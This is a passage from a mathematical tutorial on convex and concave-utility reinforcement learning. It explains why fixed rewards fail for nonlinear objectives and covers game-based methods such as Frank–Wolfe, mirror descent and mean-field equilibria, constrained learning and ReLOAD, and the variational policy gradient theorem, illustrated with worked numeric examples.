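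Let d∗ minimise f over K, suppose f is differentiable there, and let d be any other point of K. Since K is convex, a small step from d∗ towards d stays inside K, and it can't lower f. The slope of f in that direction is therefore not negative:

∇f(d∗)·(d − d∗) ≥ 0.

Setting r∗ = −∇f(d∗) turns this into

r∗·d ≤ r∗·d∗ for every d in K,

so d∗ is among the maximisers of r∗. The equation r∗·d = r∗·d∗ describes a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches K at d∗ and leaves all of K on one side. Every point where f is lower than f(d∗) lies on the other side.

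If f has a kink at d∗, the slope of a suitable line or plane touching f there can replace the gradient. In the two-person example, the kink is at p = 1/2, and weighting the two people's rewards equally gives the right slope.

For the sum of squares, ∇f(d) = 2d. At the optimum d∗ = (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), so

r∗ = −(0.2, 0.9, 0.9).

The value of this reward for any p is

r∗·d = −(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9p + 0.9 × 0.9(1−p)) = −(0.02 + 0.81) = −0.83.

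The result does not depend on p, so every policy is optimal under r∗, including p = 1/2. An agent that learns action values from r∗ would estimate the same value for both choices. If it then acts greedily, estimation errors or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule will make it always choose s1 or always choose s2, which are the two worst policies.

The vector λ∗ = −r∗ still gives the correct minimum of f. The conjugate of f at λ∗ is ‖λ∗‖²/4 = 0.415, so the minimum is 0.83 − 0.415 = 0.415. The shortcut therefore finds the optimal value without finding an optimal policy.

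The tie occurs whenever d∗ is not a corner of K, even without the symmetry between s1 and s2. In that case, d∗ is a weighted average of several corners, with positive weights. Under any reward that d∗ maximises, including the one from the gradient, none of these corners can score higher than d∗. If one scored lower, their average would also score lower than d∗, but their average is d∗. They must therefore all score the same as d∗.

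In a larger environment, r∗ can still rule out some policies. Suppose the agent in s0 has a third action that leads to a new state s3, where it stays forever, and the objective adds a penalty of 2d(s3) to the sum of squares. The best policy never visits s3 and still divides its time evenly between s1 and s2. The gradient at this policy gives the reward −(0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 2), which makes s3 worse than s1 or s2 but makes s1 and s2 equally good.

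Such exclusions are reliable. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so

f(d) − f(d∗) ≥ r∗·d∗ − r∗·d.

The left side is how far f(d) is above the minimum, and the right side is how much less reward d earns under r∗ than the optimum does. A policy that loses reward under r∗ is therefore suboptimal by at least that amount. A policy can still be suboptimal without losing any reward. For example, always going to s1 loses none, but its f is 0.405 above the minimum.

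### When a fixed reward is enough

If f is linear, the problem is already a standard one, and a fixed reward both selects the goal and ranks policies correctly.

A fixed reward can lead the agent to an optimal policy even when f isn't linear, if f has a minimiser at a corner of K. That corner is the occupancy of a deterministic policy. In the discounted case, a reward of 0 for that policy's actions and −1 for all others makes its occupancy the only maximiser of expected return.

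The gradient may not give this reward. Suppose an agent in the running example imitates an expert who always goes to s1, by minimising ‖d − d_E‖². The optimum is at p = 1, where the gradient is zero, so r∗ is zero and every policy scores the same under it. But a reward of 1 for being in s1 solves the problem, so a tie under r∗ does not prove that every other reward fails.

Lemma 1 can also hold when a fixed reward would be good enough in practice. For example, f = max(0, p − 1/2) treats every p up to 1/2 as equally good. Its minimisers fill half the segment, which isn't a face, so no reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies. But a reward for being in s2 leads to p = 0, which also minimises f. If finding one optimal policy is enough, a fixed reward works exactly when at least one deterministic policy is optimal.

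One fixed reward often can't express an objective with constraints. In the earlier example, which gives a reward of 1 per step in s1 but limits the time spent there, the best choice is p = 2/3. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty μ for each step in s1 makes the net reward there 1 − μ. If μ is below 1, the agent always goes to s1 and exceeds the limit. If μ is above 1, it never goes there, and if μ is exactly 1, every p is equally good.

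Even when a suitable reward exists, constructing it may require knowing the optimal policy. The reward of 0 and −1 above, for example, comes from that policy.

### Changing the reward slightly

If r∗ only fails because of a tie, perhaps a small change could break it. In the running example, adding a small amount ε to the reward in s1 changes the value to

−0.83 + 0.9εp.

However small ε is, the only optimum is p = 1 if ε is positive and p = 0 if it is negative. Since f is 0.82 at both points, the change turns a reward under which the best policy is optimal into one whose only optimum is among the worst policies. Changing the discount factor along with the reward doesn't help, because the value is still linear in p.

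A bonus for action entropy breaks the tie in favour of p = 1/2, but this is correct only because the best policy here chooses evenly. For an agent imitating an expert who goes to s1 three times out of four, r∗ is zero, and the bonus still leads to p = 1/2 instead of 0.75.

Choosing the reward together with the entropy bonus fixes this. If the reward is log 0.75 for going to s1 and log 0.25 for going to s2, and the bonus has weight 1, the total for the choice in s0 is −KL(agent‖expert), the negative KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's choice probabilities. Its only optimum is p = 0.75. However, the bonus, −log π(a|s), depends on the agent's action probabilities, so the sum is no longer a scalar Markov reward. The desired probabilities also have to be known in advance to write the reward.

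### Letting the reward depend on time

Lemma 1 concerns rewards that stay the same at every step. Suppose instead that r_t(s, a) can depend on the step t. In the running example, this makes no difference. The agent makes one choice, at step 0, and everything afterwards follows from it. Let R₁ be the total discounted reward of an episode that goes to s1 and R₂ that of one that goes to s2. The expected total is

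pR₁ + (1−p)R₂,

which is linear in p for any schedule of rewards.

Where the agent makes many choices, a time-dependent reward can succeed. In the single state with two actions, left and right, suppose the goal is to give each action a discounted share of 1/2. No fixed reward selects this split. But a result inside one of Skalse and Abate's proofs shows that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, each share from 0 to 1 for left is produced by some fixed sequence of lefts and rights. A time-dependent reward can therefore select an equal split by rewarding, at each step, the action that comes next in such a sequence.

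With γ = 0.9, one such sequence starts with left at steps 0 to 5, right at steps 6 to 10, and left again at step 11. Left's share of the occupancy is then 0.49994, and infinitely many further left steps, all much later, bring it to exactly one half. A reward of 1 for following the sequence and 0 for departing from it makes this behaviour the only optimum.

This works only for an agent whose policy can depend on time. For a stationary policy that goes left with probability p, the expected reward per step is ½p + ½(1−p) = ½, so every p again earns the same reward. The designer also has to work out the sequence beforehand.

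### Letting the reward depend on the whole history

The most general option is to give each complete trajectory ξ a value u(ξ), which can depend on everything in it. A policy's score is the expected value of u(ξ). This covers fixed and time-dependent rewards, and many goals they can't express, such as counting only the first visit to each state in an episode.

It still cannot express the even split in the running example. There are only two possible trajectories, one ending in s1 and the other in s2. If their values are u₁ and u₂, the score is

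pu₁ + (1−p)u₂.

At p = 1/2 this is the average of u₁ and u₂, which can't be greater than both. If u₁ and u₂ differ, one of the deterministic policies is the only optimum. If they are equal, every p gives the same value, as it did under r∗.

Subramani and colleagues apply the same linearity argument to the opposite preference, in an environment with the same layout. Their objective penalises randomness, so it ranks a mixed policy below both deterministic ones, and they show that no function of trajectories can reproduce this ranking. Extending the argument to a mixture ranked above both of its parts requires only the formula for the score.

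The argument extends to larger environments. An agent could make all its random choices before an episode begins by deciding what it would do after every possible history. Any policy is therefore equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies with memory, and its expected score is the average of theirs. If a trajectory-based reward has an optimal policy, it has a deterministic one. Such a reward can lead the agent to the right occupancy only if some deterministic policy with memory can produce that occupancy. The left-and-right example meets this condition because the agent can vary its actions within one episode. The running example doesn't, because each episode goes entirely one way or the other, so an even split requires a random choice between them.

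Preferring p = 1/2 to both alternatives also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as Subramani and colleagues' discussion of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies. The axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes to value any lottery between them the same as either outcome. Whether a sensible agent must obey the axiom is a separate question.

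## How can a changing reward solve what a fixed reward cannot?

At the optimum of the running example, the gradient gives s1 and s2 the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split to any other. A reward that changes during training can push the agent toward the even split. Whenever the agent has spent more time in s1 than in s2, the next reward is lower for s1 than for s2, so the agent goes to s2. Each policy it learns may be deterministic and score badly, but their average approaches the optimum.

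### A game between policies and costs

The min-max problem from the previous section has the payoff

L(d, λ) = λ·d − f∗(λ).

Zahavy and colleagues treat this problem as a zero-sum game. A policy player chooses a policy, with occupancy d, to minimize L, while a cost player chooses a cost λ(s, a) for each state-action pair to maximize it. For a fixed λ, the policy player faces a standard reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. The term −f∗(λ) keeps the costs from growing without limit.

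In this problem, the cost player chooses λ after seeing d. Choosing first would give the same value, because L is linear in d and concave in λ, and K is convex and bounded. But good and bad policies could then have the same cost, leaving the agent no reason to prefer the good ones. The two players therefore play many rounds, so that the costs can change in response to what the agent has done.

### Playing in rounds

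Zahavy and colleagues adapt their procedure from one by Jacob Abernethy and Jun-Kun Wang (2017). In each round k, from 1 to N:

1. The cost player looks at the earlier occupancies d₁, …, dₖ₋₁ and chooses λₖ.
2. The policy player receives the reward −λₖ and chooses a policy, with occupancy dₖ.

The procedure returns the average occupancy d̄ = (1/N) Σₖ dₖ. A mixture policy that picks one of the N policies at random for each episode has exactly this occupancy. Zahavy and colleagues call the procedure a "meta-algorithm" because many learning algorithms can fill the two roles.

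How close d̄ comes to the optimum depends on each player's regret, which measures how much better the best single choice would have done over all the rounds. Averaged per round, the two regrets are

R_cost = max over λ of (1/N) Σₖ L(dₖ, λ) − (1/N) Σₖ L(dₖ, λₖ),

R_policy = (1/N) Σₖ L(dₖ, λₖ) − min over d of (1/N) Σₖ L(d, λₖ).

(The paper's text accidentally swaps the arguments in the two players' losses.) The main result is that

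f(d̄) − min f ≤ R_cost + R_policy.

The proof is short:

f(d̄) = max over λ of L(d̄, λ)

= max over λ of (1/N) Σₖ L(dₖ, λ)

= (1/N) Σₖ L(dₖ, λₖ) + R_cost

= min over d of (1/N) Σₖ L(d, λₖ) + R_policy + R_cost

≤ min over d of f(d) + R_policy + R_cost.

The first line is the conjugate formula. The second holds because λ·d is linear in d, so averaging the occupancies is the same as averaging the payoffs. The next two lines use the definitions of regret, and the last holds because L(d, λₖ) ≤ f(d) for every λₖ. If both regrets shrink towards zero as N grows, f(d̄) approaches the minimum.

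The players can also estimate how far f(d̄) is from the minimum of f over K. For any cost vector λ, the smallest value of L(d, λ) over d in K is at most min f, and computing it means solving one ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If λ̄ is the average of the costs so far, min f therefore lies between the smallest value of L(d, λ̄) and f(d̄). Zahavy and colleagues use L(d̄, λ̄) as the lower bound instead, but this can exceed min f before the game has converged.

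Only the first line of the proof needs f to be convex. If f isn't convex, the game minimises the largest convex function below f instead. Suppose the agent in the running example must *maximise* the sum of squares, so f = −‖d‖² on K. The best policies are p = 0 and p = 1, where f = −0.82. The largest convex function below f is flat at −0.82, so every p solves the game, including p = 1/2, even though f is −0.415 there.

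### Follow the leader

The simplest cost player chooses whichever λ would have done best in all the rounds so far, a strategy known as follow the leader. It maximises

Σⱼ L(dⱼ, λ) over j < k,

which is the same as maximising λ·d̄ₖ₋₁ − f∗(λ), where d̄ₖ₋₁ = (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ dⱼ is the average of the earlier occupancies. The solution is the slope of f at that average:

λₖ = ∇f(d̄ₖ₋₁).

The agent's next reward is therefore −∇f evaluated at d̄ₖ₋₁, the average of its occupancy measures so far. When f is the sum of squares, this reward is −2d̄ₖ₋₁, so the agent receives less reward in states it has visited more.

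The paper's definition after equation 6 omits the factor 1/(k−1), so d̄ₖ₋₁ would be a sum instead of an average. For the sum of squares, the omission only rescales the reward. For an agent imitating an expert who goes to s1 three times out of four, the gradient is 2(d̄ₖ₋₁ − d_E), and a growing sum would soon outweigh d_E. The agent's average would then drift to p = 1/2 instead of 0.75.

Suppose the policy player in the running example learns the best policy for each reward, starts with p = 1, and breaks ties in favour of s1. The first five rounds go as follows:

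| Round | Reward in s1 | Reward in s2 | Policy chosen | Average p | f of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | p = 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 0 | p = 0 | 1/2 | 0.415 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | p = 1 (tie) | 2/3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.6 | p = 0 | 1/2 | 0.415 |
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.9 | p = 1 (tie) | 3/5 | 0.431 |

The average reaches the optimum after two rounds. The tie in round 3 is the same one that made the fixed reward fail, and the agent again goes to one extreme, but this has little effect because the next reward corrects it. The objective at the average is exactly at its minimum after an even number of rounds, and 0.405/N² above it after an odd number N.

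Every policy in the table scores 0.82 on its own, and running more rounds never improves this. Keeping only the latest policy after round 1,000 would leave an engineer with one of the two worst policies available.

### The Frank–Wolfe method

When the cost player follows the leader and the policy player finds the best policy for each reward, the procedure is a classic optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. To minimise a convex function over a polytope, their method replaces the function with its tangent plane at the current point, finds a corner where the plane is lowest, and moves part of the way there. Here the current point is d̄ₖ₋₁, the corner is the occupancy of a deterministic policy, and the move is

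d̄ₖ = (1 − 1/k) d̄ₖ₋₁ + (1/k) dₖ.

We can also show how fast it converges. Suppose that f is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and let R be the greatest distance between two points of K. A step of size 1/k then gives

f(d̄ₖ) ≤ f(d̄ₖ₋₁) + (1/k) ∇f(d̄ₖ₋₁)·(dₖ − d̄ₖ₋₁) + βR²/(2k²).

Since dₖ minimises ∇f(d̄ₖ₋₁)·d over K, replacing it with the optimum d∗ can only increase the right side. By convexity, ∇f(d̄ₖ₋₁)·(d∗ − d̄ₖ₋₁) is at most f(d∗) − f(d̄ₖ₋₁). Writing hₖ for the gap f(d̄ₖ) − f(d∗), we get

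hₖ ≤ (1 − 1/k) hₖ₋₁ + βR²/(2k²).

Multiplying by k and summing over the rounds gives h_N ≤ βR²(1 + ln N)/(2N), so the error falls roughly as 1/N. Slightly larger steps remove the logarithm from the bound.

Hazan and colleagues use a small constant step instead and prove that errors in the policies and occupancy estimates do not build up over rounds. If each policy is within ε₁ of the best for its reward, and each estimated occupancy is within ε₀ of the truth in every entry, these errors add at most ε₁ + 2βε₀ to the final error, however many rounds there are.

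They also tried the method on three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, swinging a pendulum, and moving a four-legged robot called Ant. Ant's state has 29 dimensions, too many to count visits to each state directly, so they counted visits on a coarse grid over a seven-dimensional summary of the state. As they added policies to the mixture, Ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

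Zahavy and colleagues point out that one of the two apprenticeship learning algorithms Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 is essentially Frank–Wolfe, with reward d_E − d̄. The other is a variant that, after each round, recalculates the best weights for all the policies found so far. To match the expert with p = 0.75, this variant needs only the policies p = 1 and p = 0, which it weights 0.75 and 0.25. The plain average first reaches 0.75 in round 4 and then moves away from it. On a polytope, if f is smooth and strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount in every direction), the variant's error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

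### More cautious costs

Follow the leader works well when f is smooth, because a small change in the average occupancy then produces a small change in the costs. If f has a kink, the costs can jump. For example, the objective might be to maximise the smaller of two people's rewards, one earned in s1 and the other in s2. Follow the leader then gives all the weight to whichever person has received less so far, however small the difference.

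Mirror descent moves the costs gradually. It chooses

λₖ = argmax over λ of [g·λ − B(λ, λₖ₋₁)/η],

where g is the gradient of L with respect to λ in the previous round, B measures the distance from the previous costs, and η sets the size of the step. (Zahavy and colleagues print a plus sign before the distance, which would favour large jumps.) If B is half the squared Euclidean distance, this is ordinary gradient ascent. If B is a KL divergence, it becomes the multiplicative weights method.

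In the two-person example, multiplicative weights starts with weight w on the first person and 1−w on the second. If w is above one half, the agent goes to s1, the first person gains 0.9, and the ratio w/(1−w) shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.9η). A round in s2 multiplies the ratio by e^(0.9η). The weights eventually hover around one half, and the average of p also approaches one half. Under standard conditions, mirror descent's average regret falls as 1/√N, more slowly than the 1/N that follow the leader can achieve on suitably curved problems.

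### Learning the policies

The policy player has an advantage over the cost player because it sees the current costs before it moves. If it plays the best policy for λₖ in every round, a strategy called best response, no fixed policy could have done better over all the rounds, so its regret is at most zero. Any algorithm that can solve a standard reinforcement learning problem can find these policies, and in this sense Zahavy and colleagues reduce convex MDPs to reward maximisation.

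Solving a whole learning problem in every round is slow, so the agent can instead improve its policy a little each time and move on to the next reward. It must still explore, since it doesn't know the transition probabilities. UCRL2, an algorithm from 2010, handles this with optimism: it keeps a set of transition probabilities that are consistent with the data and plans as if the most favourable of them were true. The agent then either earns a high reward or learns about a part of the environment that it had misjudged.

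Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that any standard algorithm can cope with changing rewards, provided the agent knows the current reward. For UCRL2, they state an average regret of order DS√(A log(N/δ)/N). Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states.

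Their proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. Their version of UCRL2 computes a new policy at every step, and they say that the last part of the original analysis carries over unchanged. In that analysis, each change of policy can add as much as D to the total regret. This is harmless in the original algorithm, which rarely changes policy. But if the policy changes at every step, the agent might spend all its time travelling towards new destinations, and the total regret could grow as fast as the number of steps.

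### From a mixture to one policy

Storing a thousand policies and drawing one for each episode is awkward, but a single stationary policy can have the same occupancy. It comes from applying the usual division to the average:

π(a | s) = Σₖ dₖ(s, a) / Σₖ dₖ(s).

In each state, the formula weights each policy by how often it visits that state. In the running example, the mixture of p = 1 and p = 0 becomes p = 1/2. In a larger environment, the formula requires knowing how often every policy visits every state, which may be harder to estimate than the policies were to learn. The stationary policy matches the mixture's expected occupancy, but single episodes can differ, as they do between the agent that tosses a coin once per episode and the one that tosses it at every step.

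### A crowd instead of an opponent

Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, give the changing reward another interpretation. Their model is a mean-field game, which describes a population so large that no single member affects the whole. All members face the same environment, and each one's reward depends on how the population spreads out. For a convex MDP, the reward is

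r_d = −∇f(d),

where d is the occupancy of the population.

In the running example, each member receives a penalty of 1.8p per step in s1 and 1.8(1−p) in s2, where p is the share of the population that went to s1. The penalty in each state therefore grows with the share of the population there. If 60% choose s1, anyone there would do better in s2. At p = 1/2 nobody gains by switching, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. The tie between the states made the fixed reward useless, but here it keeps the population evenly split, because any drift makes the penalty larger in the more crowded state.

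Geist and colleagues prove that when f is convex, its minimisers are exactly the Nash equilibria of this game. The proof uses the condition from the previous section, that ∇f(d∗)·(d − d∗) is never negative. In this game, the condition means that no member can gain by switching to another policy.

Exploitability measures progress as the most that one member could gain by switching while everyone else stays put. By convexity, it is never smaller than f(d) − min f, and the agent can compute it without knowing the minimum, so it is useful as a stopping rule. In the example, exploitability at p = 2/3 is 0.36, although f is only 0.045 above its minimum. At p = 1/2, exploitability is zero and f is at its minimum.

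Hazan and colleagues' method is fictitious play, an old procedure in which players repeatedly choose the best response to the average of past behaviour. Geist and colleagues used this connection to derive a convergence rate for fictitious play in these games. For smooth f, its error falls as 1/N and its exploitability as 1/√N.

Another algorithm, online mirror descent for policies, comes from the mean-field literature. In each round, it evaluates the current policy under the reward −∇f(d), where d is that policy's occupancy, adds the resulting action values to a running total, and makes actions with higher totals more likely. This reverses the players' roles in the earlier game. The policy player now moves first and cautiously, and the cost player sees the policy and gives the best response. The cost player's regret is therefore at most zero, so the general bound depends only on the policy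 player's regret.

In the running example, the two actions' values differ by 16.2(2p−1) in favour of the less crowded state. If the algorithm starts at p = 0.9 and multiplies the values by 0.1 before adding them, p goes to 0.71, then 0.55, then 0.51. The policies themselves approach the optimum, so there is no need to average them. If the multiplier is too large, p overshoots and oscillates.

Geist and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a small grid of four rooms on four tasks: visiting states evenly, matching a target distribution, obeying a constraint and balancing three rewards. Mirror descent improved faster on all four for the same number of policy evaluations. The environment was small and fully known, so the results don't show how the algorithms compare when learning from samples.

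The mean-field equivalence also matters for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. An observer who assumes a fixed reward and sees an agent split its time evenly between s1 and s2 can conclude only that the two states are equally good. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) shows that standard inverse reinforcement learning does not directly apply to agents with concave utilities, and uses the equivalence to describe which rewards are consistent with their behaviour.

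### How much experience does it take?

So far, the number of rounds has been the measure of efficiency, but a learning agent also has to estimate occupancies and transition probabilities from experience. The table shows how much experience different methods need to come within ε of the optimum, ignoring logarithms and all factors except ε.

| Method | Setting | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues, smooth objective | Discounted, finite states | 1/ε³ episodes |
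| Hazan and colleagues, entropy | Discounted, finite states | 1/ε⁶ episodes |
| Zahavy and colleagues, approximate best response | Average reward, costs from exact occupancies | 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ samples |
| Zahavy and colleagues, UCRL2 | Average reward, costs from exact occupancies | 1/ε² steps |
| Lin and colleagues, new data each round | Fixed-length episodes, known features | 1/ε⁴ episodes |
| Lin and colleagues, reused data | Fixed-length episodes, known features | 1/ε² episodes, plus a projection error |

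Part of Hazan and colleagues' 1/ε³ comes from estimating occupancies. Their method takes about β/ε rounds, and each round estimates an occupancy to within about ε/β. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the data, so each round uses about β²/ε² episodes, for a total of about β³/ε³.

Entropy is harder because it is not smooth. Its gradient contains −log d(s), which is infinite in a state the agent has never visited. After the first round of the running example, with p = 1, the reward for s2 would be infinite. Hazan and colleagues replace log d(s) with log(d(s) + σ) for a small σ. To keep the answer accurate, σ must shrink in proportion to ε, and β then grows as 1/ε. The β³/ε³ term therefore grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes.

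When the best response is approximate, the number of samples needed depends on how fast the cost player's average regret falls over N rounds. If it falls as 1/N, about 1/ε rounds are enough. Solving round k to an accuracy of 1/k takes about k² samples, so the total is about 1/ε³. If it falls only as 1/√N, the game needs about 1/ε² rounds. Round k then needs an accuracy of only 1/√k, which takes about k samples, so the total is about 1/ε⁴.

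UCRL2 makes a single update per round, and its regret falls as 1/√N, so N must grow as 1/ε² to reach an error of ε. Apart from the gap in the proof, this figure requires the cost player to know the true occupancies. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that estimating each occupancy from new data would raise the total back to 1/ε³, and conjecture that reusing old data to learn the transition probabilities would restore 1/ε².

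Later work reached that rate without being handed the occupancies. Lin and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Moreno and co-authors with achieving 1/ε² when the states are few enough to list. Their own result extends it to large environments with a simple hidden structure, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′).

The agent knows the feature vectors φ and ψ and must learn only the matrix M. In each round, the algorithm estimates M and the current policy's occupancy, takes the gradient of the objective as a temporary reward, adds a bonus for poorly explored regions, and adjusts the policy slightly. The slower version estimates the occupancy from new episodes in every round. The faster version reuses episodes from earlier policies, which visited states at different rates than the current one. It corrects for this difference one step of the episode at a time, using a regression on the features.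 The remaining projection error depends on the class of policies.

The rate of 1/ε² matches what Lin and colleagues report for ordinary rewards in comparable settings, so a nonlinear objective need not make learning slower. Their assumptions exclude some objectives from the earlier sections. The objective must be smooth, which rules out a worst case over several rewards and means that entropy again needs a smoothing constant. Each entry of the gradient must also depend on only a limited number of occupancy entries. The guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies, not to the last one.

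*Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* takes a related approach and proves that the error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. Its main advantage is that each update has a simple formula, which avoids the computationally demanding step of projecting back onto the set of achievable occupancies.

### Adding constraints

The cost player can also enforce limits. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 per step in s1 but may spend at most 0.6 of its time there, and no fixed penalty μ leads it reliably to the best choice, p = 2/3. The cost player instead treats μ as a price that it can change from round to round:

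L(p, μ) = −0.9p + μ(0.9p − 0.6), with μ ≥ 0.

If the agent always goes to s1, it exceeds the limit by 0.3, and gradient ascent raises μ in proportion. Once μ is above 1, the agent switches to s2, which puts it 0.6 below the limit, and μ drops twice as fast as it rose. Over time, the agent goes to s1 in two rounds for every round it goes to s2, so the average of p approaches 2/3.

Zahavy and colleagues extend this to constraints of the form g(d) ≤ 0 with g convex. The policy player can only handle linear costs, so they also write g through its conjugate:

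μ g(d) = max over v of μ[v·d − g∗(v)].

The product of the two unknowns μ and v spoils the concavity that the game needs. Substituting ζ = μv turns the expression into

ζ·d − μ g∗(ζ/μ),

which is jointly concave in ζ and μ. The policy player now faces the cost vector λ + ζ, with one ζ for each constraint, and needs no new algorithm. The cost player has a harder task, because if d breaks a constraint, an ever higher price makes L arbitrarily large. Follow the leader can then call for an infinite price, so Zahavy and colleagues suggest mirror descent.

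They tested a constraint of this kind in Deep Sea, a task where the agent gets a positive reward only if it takes exactly the right sequence of actions. Their agent maximised reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy above half the maximum possible. The underlying algorithm, Impala, does badly on this task, but with the constraint it did about as well as a method designed for difficult exploration. The experiment was a proof of concept with a basic agent and no tuning.

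A mixture satisfies its constraints only on average. In the running example, two thirds of the policies break the limit and the rest earn nothing. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation…* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that should stay in a safe zone in the middle, but whose mixture alternates between straying left and straying right. The two errors cancel, so the mixture appears to meet the constraints even though every policy in it enters a danger zone.

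They prove that one can select a single policy whose value of L is close to that of the equilibrium, but this policy may break the constraints. At μ = 1 in the running example, L is −0.6 for every p, so p = 1 has exactly the equilibrium value and still breaks the limit. In their warehouse simulations, however, the method did find a single policy that met all the constraints.

### Making the last policy good

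Most deep learning systems keep only the latest version of a neural network. Averaging the weights of all the versions doesn't produce the average of their behaviours. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong when a simulated robot is trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the robot swings between walking normally, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground. Averaging the results over several runs hides these swings, so learning looks stable.

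A very small game shows why this happens. One player picks x to minimise xy, and the other picks y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η, then x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. Their average can still converge to it, because they circle around it.

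ReLOAD's remedy is to replace the current gradient g with 2g − g′, where g′ is the gradient from the previous step. This extrapolates the other player's movement, and the path curves inwards. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one player isn't enough in some games, so the learning algorithm has to change as well as the updates to the Lagrange multipliers.

The ReLOAD paper proves that, for constrained MDPs with linear limits, the latest policy and Lagrange multipliers converge to an equilibrium if the steps are small enough. The proof covers updates made directly to the occupancy, not to a neural network. In simulated walking and reaching tasks, ReLOAD reduced the oscillations during training, and the height-limited robot learned to walk on its knees. The paper leaves general convex MDPs to future work.

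ReLOAD's success is consistent with Lemma 1, even though its Lagrange multipliers settle and its reward becomes practically fixed. A new agent trained on that final reward could still end up with any of the policies that tie under it. ReLOAD finds the right one because each update starts from the previous policy and stays close to it, so the result depends on the whole sequence of rewards. In the experiments, agents trained with fixed multipliers estimated from earlier runs did worse than ReLOAD.

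*Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) gives a similar result for mean-field games with a fixed number of steps that satisfy a monotonicity condition. For the crowd game above, this condition is equivalent to f being convex. The paper's algorithm produces policies that converge to the set of equilibria without averaging, provided that the first policy gives every action a positive probability.

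## How does policy gradient work without a reward function?

Most deep reinforcement learning systems keep a single policy instead of a growing mixture. A vector of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determines the action probabilities. Training repeatedly moves θ a short way along the policy gradient, the direction that improves the objective fastest. For ordinary reward, a classic theorem shows how to estimate this gradient from the agent's own episodes. A convex MDP has no fixed reward to use in that theorem, but its objective still has a gradient, and there are two ways to compute it.

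Policy-gradient methods usually maximise an objective, so we use the concave function F = −f here. The policy with parameters θ has occupancy d_θ. We write ∇_θ for the gradient with respect to θ and ∇F(d) for the gradient of F with respect to the occupancy d.

### The ordinary theorem

For a fixed reward r, the policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and co-authors published in 2000, is

∇_θ(r·d_θ) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s) Q(s, a) ∇_θπ(a | s).

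Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and d(s) is how much time the agent spends in s. Changing θ changes how often the agent takes each action in s.

The policy gradient theorem needs additive reward so that Q can summarise the future. An action can't change earlier rewards, and later rewards add up, so Q only has to give their expected sum. A nonlinear objective generally has no such number, for the same reason that Bellman's equation fails.

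In the running example, take p itself as the parameter. The agent spends 0.1 of its time in s0, and going to s1 is worth r(s0) + 9r(s1), because 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The theorem gives

0.1 × (9r(s1) − 9r(s2)) = 0.9(r(s1) − r(s2)).

For the sum of squares, we can differentiate the formula for f directly. The slope of F is −1.62(2p − 1), which is −0.972 at p = 0.8, and any correct method must give the same value. The slope is negative, so the agent should go to s1 less often.

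### The variational theorem

By the chain rule,

∇_θF(d_θ) = Σₛ,ₐ [∂F/∂d(s, a)] ∇_θd_θ(s, a).

Zhang and colleagues considered estimating the two factors separately and decided against it. The first depends on the current occupancy, which the agent doesn't know, and estimates of a distribution over a large space converge slowly. The second is a separate gradient for every state-action pair. They used the Fenchel conjugate instead. Since F = −f, the conjugate formula becomes

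F(d) = the smallest value of z·d + f∗(−z) over all z,

where z has one entry per state-action pair and plays the part of a reward. Their Variational Policy Gradient Theorem, in this notation, is

∇_θF(d_θ) = the limit, as δ shrinks to 0, of the x that maximises

min over z of [z·d_θ + δ ∇_θ(z·d_θ)·x + f∗(−z)] − (δ/2)‖x‖².

The vector x has as many entries as θ and represents a direction in which to move the parameters. The agent can estimate everything that involves its environment, because z·d_θ is the ordinary expected reward when the reward is z, and ∇_θ(z·d_θ) is the policy gradient for that reward.

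The proof has two steps. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of d_θ with respect to θ, so that ∇_θ(z·d_θ)·x = z·Jx. The square bracket is then

z·(d_θ + δJx) + f∗(−z),

and by the conjugate formula its minimum over z is F(d_θ + δJx), the objective at a slightly shifted occupancy. What remains is to maximise

F(d_θ + δJx) − (δ/2)‖x‖²

over x. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by δ gives

x = Jᵀ∇F(d_θ + δJx).

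As δ shrinks, x stays bounded, so the shift δJx disappears and x tends to Jᵀ∇F(d_θ), which is the chain rule again.

At p = 0.8 in the running example, d = (0.1, 0.72, 0.18) and J = (0, 0.9, −0.9). The maximising x is −0.972/(1 + 3.24δ), which equals −0.734 for δ = 0.1, −0.941 for δ = 0.01 and −0.969 for δ = 0.001, and approaches −0.972 as δ goes to 0.

### Estimating the gradient from episodes

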